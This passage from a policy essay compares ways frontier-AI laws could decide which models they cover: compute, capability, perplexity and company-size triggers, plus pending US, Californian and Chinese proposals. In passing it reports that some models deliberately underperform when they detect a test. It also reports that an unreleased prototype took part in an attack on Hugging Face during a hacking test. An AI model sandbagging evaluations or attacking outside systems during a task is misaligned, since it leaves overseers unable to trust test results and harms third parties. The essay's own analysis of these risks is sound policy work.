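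Meta could contest the presumption, since its model is no longer among the most advanced. The European Commission would consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, and would have to hear Meta before rejecting the argument. Meta would also have more time than with a new model, because providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's test of generality excludes harmless systems that only play chess, sharpen images or compose music. But the Commission's examples of excluded models also include those built solely for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems", a description that Qureshi and colleagues think closely matches ESM3.

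In California, a company that trained the successor with poor methods could have the same duties as a frontier developer, even if the resulting chatbot was mediocre. Few companies would knowingly spend over $100 million on a mediocre model, so this kind of misclassification is rare for now, and the duties are fairly light.

Lowering the compute thresholds to reach small dangerous models would also bring far more harmless systems under regulation. Puri compared fraud and disinformation campaigns with ordinary tasks such as transcribing calls, filtering spam, predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems. Each of the ordinary tasks needed more compute than any of the campaigns. Most of these figures concern running models, so they don't translate directly into a training threshold, but they suggest that a compute limit low enough to stop such campaigns would also catch a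 great deal of normal business and academic work.

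## Other ways to decide which systems are covered

Companies, researchers and officials have proposed replacing or supplementing the present triggers. Some proposals would keep counting training operations but lower the threshold. Others would base coverage on a model's capabilities or the company's size, or impose duties at every stage of development. Two cases from 2026 are a good test of each proposal: the internal-only prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the Claude models that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

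### A threshold of 10^25 for large developers

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed federal duties for developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute figure is the same as the EU's, but the EU has no test of company size. The money test resembles California's, with two changes. It counts only revenue from AI, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue would not qualify just because it had trained a large model for its own use. It also accepts spending in place of revenue, which brings in a laboratory that has no revenue and is funded by investors. SB 53 exempts such a laboratory from its heavier duties. A start-up that spent $600 million a year and had no revenue would still not be covered, even if it trained the successor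 model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53's lighter duties would apply to that start-up.

The accompanying essay, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, applies the rules only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a large developer's smaller models would not be covered. These could include the 20-billion-parameter student model that learned from the example model.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that it is about one hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and that it would burden smaller firms and independent developers with rules meant for more advanced AI. Rich companies could absorb the cost more easily, which would give them an advantage.

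Sacks would be right about a threshold of 10^25 if the June proposal had no money test. A training run of that size costs about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour, which many start-ups can afford, but the money test exempts them. The comparison with 10^27 also looks weaker now, because Anthropic disclosed four days later that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most companies. A company whose models all exceed 10^26 operations gains no new duties when the threshold falls, while the rules would newly cover most of the models Anthropic released this year. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules for its competitors, but it doesn't address the point about cost, because a rule can bind Anthropic and still hurt a smaller rival more.

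The proposal would have covered the low-compute Claude models that took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train. It would very probably have covered OpenAI's prototype too, because it applies to any company that develops a model, whether or not the company releases it, and a prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to have taken fewer than 10^25 operations. But as algorithms improve, models that fall below this threshold would become as capable as those it was meant to cover. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 delays this by only about 15 months. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its framework and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities if the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

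A trigger also can't make up for weak duties on the systems it covers. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a dangerous model, and that outside evaluators could certify themselves. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. That makes the choice of trigger riskier, because a model below a federal threshold might not be covered by any frontier AI law. Anthropic has said it will revise the part that overrides state laws.

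OpenAI published its own federal proposal eight days before Anthropic's. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated commentary on OpenAI's proposal, finds that it specifies how state law would be overridden in far more detail than how thresholds would be defined or measurements made.

### Tests of what a model can do

A capability trigger would cover any model that, when tested, shows a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. This measures the danger more directly than any of the alternatives. It would apply equally well whether a model was trained with 10^24 operations or 10^27, and whether or not it had been released.

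Companies already use capability triggers in their own safety policies. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work with the model until it had stronger security controls. A capability trigger can therefore take effect before launch. In this case, though, OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided how to respond.

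Before training, developers have no model to test and can only predict its abilities from the planned compute and their experience with earlier models. During pre-training they can test unfinished versions, but these lack the post-training that may supply much of the final model's skill. By the time tests are reliable, the model's parameters have existed for weeks, thieves could have copied them, and employees may already be using the model. A law that requires developers to guard the parameters during training, or to give notice of a training run, therefore needs a trigger that applies earlier.

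In the Hugging Face incident, the test itself caused the harm. A trigger based on the test's result would have applied to the prototype only after the attack had begun. To prevent that kind of accident, the law has to regulate how companies run the tests.

Capability tests can also give developers and regulators the wrong answer. A model's score depends on how long it can reason before answering, and some models deliberately perform worse when they detect a test. A company that wants to stay below a threshold has little reason to test its model's full abilities thoroughly. Supporters can answer that independent testers reduce this problem, and that even a rough test of hacking ability is better evidence of that ability than the amount of training compute. That seems right for deciding which safeguards a finished model needs. It is less convincing as a case for using tests alone to decide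 which models the law covers, because someone must first choose which of the thousands of new models to test.

### One score for general capability

A regulator could use an overall capability score instead of separate tests for each danger. The best-known candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that the index doesn't saturate the way individual benchmarks do, with strong models all scoring near the maximum. Unlike a compute threshold, a threshold at a fixed score would also continue to mark the same level of capability as algorithms improve.

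The score is imprecise. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the interval spans about six months of progress at the frontier. If the law set the threshold at 155, Google could not have said with any confidence whether its model was above or below it.

An average score is also a poor measure of particular dangers, and a DNA model like Evo 2 can't be tested on mathematics or programming. The index would work better for the two cases from 2026. The Claude models that advanced the frontier must have scored near the top however much compute they were trained with, and OpenAI could have run the same benchmarks on its prototype, though again only once the model existed.

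### Pre-training loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that is available earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing pre-training loss. For each token of a test text, one takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the loss, also called log-perplexity, is:

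loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability of each actual next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model with a loss of 0.90, roughly that of GPT-4o, gives the right token a geometric mean probability of about 41 per cent. At a loss of 0.69, that probability is 50 per cent. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear when models reach losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

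Pachocki proposed that developers voluntarily commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A legislature could use the same limits less strictly, as thresholds that trigger duties like outside testing or secure storage.

Loss has advantages over compute as a trigger. A developer that finds a better algorithm gets a lower loss from the same number of operations, so it can't avoid a loss threshold by becoming more efficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute for this reason. Developers also measure loss throughout pre-training, and Kaplan notes that it can help forecast how strong a model will be afterwards. A loss trigger could therefore apply before a model was finished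 or used, but it could apply to a model that was only planned if regulators relied on a forecast.

Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies can game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica adds, from the same post, that companies could use the time gained by a limit to find better ways to train.

The first objection is the most serious if loss is used as a legal trigger. A law with a loss threshold of 0.88 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's figures show little difference in pre-training even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A threshold just below GPT-4's loss could have missed the progress reasoning models made in that time.

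Ivanov tried to measure this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight scores, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading closed models, models just outside a loss threshold could still gain about 7 points a year. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over, particularly if a limit gave companies a reason to put all their effort into post-training.

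A limit on pre-training perplexity is easier to game than one might expect. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would catch this immediately. To catch less obvious versions, someone might have to read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to bring out what the company had hidden. Sometimes there may be no clear answer, for instance if a company stops training its models to predict the next token and uses another objective.

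Companies that report honestly can still get different losses for equally good models, because loss is averaged over tokens and companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms of their predicted probabilities add up to −700 for each. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses are 0.70 and 0.54. Anthropic's models would therefore look much closer to a fixed limit than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one test text for all companies.

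They conclude that a limit on loss would be worth having but worse than other ways of slowing development, mainly because companies would store up better algorithms and could catch up quickly once the limit was lifted. That concern matters less for a trigger, which imposes duties but doesn't stop anyone from training.

A loss trigger could have applied to OpenAI's prototype, because such a trigger requires neither a release nor a minimum amount of compute. OpenAI's published figures include a model that it has not released, so loss can be measured without a release. The trigger could also have covered low-compute Claude models, at least those whose strength comes from pre-training. It would not have covered a DNA model, because loss on English text is not a meaningful measure of such a model.

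### The developer as the unit

These proposals all start with a feature of the model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, propose starting with the company. A law would apply to developers above a certain size, measured for example by annual spending on AI research and development, and its duties could extend to everything those developers do with AI.

They argue that many of the risks don't come from any single model. An employee who sabotages a training run, a weak security team, or dozens of small models working together can cause harm even if no model passes a threshold. Similarly, supervisors can oversee a large bank without first classifying each of its loans.

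Company size is also easy to know in advance. The law can cover a developer that spent $2 billion last year from 1 January, before the developer has planned its next model. The compute used to train a single model has become a worse guide to which models are at the frontier, but Kaplan still thinks that companies need vast amounts of compute for their research as a whole. If so, a frontier developer will keep spending heavily even when each of its models takes little compute to train. This is probably the best argument for an entity-based trigger after Anthropic's disclosure.

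SB 53 is only partly entity-based, because most of its duties concern frontier models. Under a fully entity-based law, a large developer would also have to guard and assess its smaller models, such as the example model and the student model distilled from it.

Critics of size tests have a point when they object, much as Newsom did in vetoing SB 1047 and CCIA did later, that size is not a measure of danger. The Arc Institute, which built Evo 2, presumably spends far less than $1 billion a year on AI, and a criminal who fine-tunes a downloaded model for $270 spends even less. As the cost of a given capability falls, more developers below any spending threshold will be able to build what only the largest developers can build now.

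The test also catches companies that pose little danger. A carmaker could spend $1 billion on self-driving software, and an online shop could spend as much on product recommendations. Lawmakers could exclude such work, but they would have to define it, and companies would have a reason to describe their spending as exempt. A listed company's accounts show its total research spending, but often not how much of it went to AI. Counting affiliates' spending together, as SB 53 does with revenue, would at least stop companies from splitting up to stay below the threshold.

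The usual reply is to combine the tests, as Anthropic proposes. A minimum of 10^25 operations excludes the carmaker and the shop, but it again leaves a large developer's smaller models uncovered. Another option is to apply light duties to the whole company and heavier ones only to models that pass a second test.

A threshold based on developers' spending would cover the prototype and the low-compute Claude models, because OpenAI and Anthropic both spend more than any plausible threshold. OpenAI might still not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face if the rules defined an incident narrowly.

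### California's proposal for all developers

The Governor of California announced recommendations from the state's November 2026 review that the state should take over from companies in setting baseline standards for "all AI companies". Independent experts would test and verify safety at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

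These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to turn them into law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on them with the legislature in January.

Taken literally, the announcement covers any AI company. The two people with a recipe chatbot would be covered if they moved from Chengdu to Sacramento. A non-profit research institute might not be, since it isn't obviously a company, although the announcement also uses the phrase "all AI developers". Whether models like Evo 2 are covered depends on which of the two terms applies.

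In August OpenAI had asked California for something partly similar. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, because large companies already have the systems and money to comply and competitors may not. OpenAI's own tighter controls took "substantial engineering work", which supports the concern about cost.

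California could respond by making the baseline duties very light. A company whose model never escapes would have no escape to report, and a small firm that rents a model has no parameters to guard. Independent testing at every stage would be more expensive, and the announcement describes it in one place as oversight of "powerful AI models". To limit testing to those models, the state would have to define "powerful", so it would again need a compute, capability or size threshold for the expensive duties.

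With or without such a threshold, rules that apply from training onwards would have covered OpenAI's prototype long before the July test, if it counted as powerful. They would also have covered the low-compute Claude models, unless California defined powerful models by the old figure of 10^26.

The cap on recursive self-improvement would depend on what a developer uses its models for. This comes closest to covering the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, but the announcement defines recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input", and Anthropic's researchers still direct the work. A power that begins only once people are no longer involved would come too late to slow progress towards that point.

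### The bills before Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress or circulating as drafts in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in the point at which they would apply.

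Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as roughly what the Trump administration already does informally. The licence requirement would apply earlier than China's public-service trigger, but it would not cover a model that its developer never plans to release, such as the prototype.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would address that case directly by having government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before "internal or external deployment". Its effect on the prototype would depend largely on whether a hacking test counts as internal deployment or comes before it. Evaluators who ran or supervised the test could have insisted on better containment, but if the company could run its own tests first, the attack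 might have happened before they arrived.

The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to its research, and require a set level of human oversight. A developer could exceed the growth limit without any one of its models being unusually capable, and its regulator would need the kind of internal evidence that METR saw at Anthropic.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it leaves the testing to independent organisations. The November revision adds recursive self-improvement, a danger that can arise entirely inside a company, to the bill's catastrophic risks.

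Besides setting when the government acts, each bill needs to define the models it covers. If Congress adopted the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, even SAFE's inspectors would have no authority over most of the Claude models released in 2026. A fixed threshold would work less well by the time it applied, because most of SAFE's measures would begin 18 months after it became law. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would by then have fallen by a factor of about 15.

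### Chinese proposals

Chinese proposals for regulating models before public launch are less developed. The Nanjing University scholars' draft law could cover a model at that stage, but the capabilities it treats as high-risk mostly reflect the old concern with public opinion. A court or regulator would have to interpret them broadly to include a model that is good at hacking.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 comes closer by using a system's level of intelligence as a criterion. If regulators made this criterion binding and specified how to measure intelligence, they could cover both the prototype and a model trained with little compute, but only once the model existed.

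Trivium China expects safety checks before release. These would probably be the easiest to introduce, because they would build on the filing system that Chinese providers already know. They would cover a low-compute model intended for public release, but not a prototype that a company plans to keep in-house.
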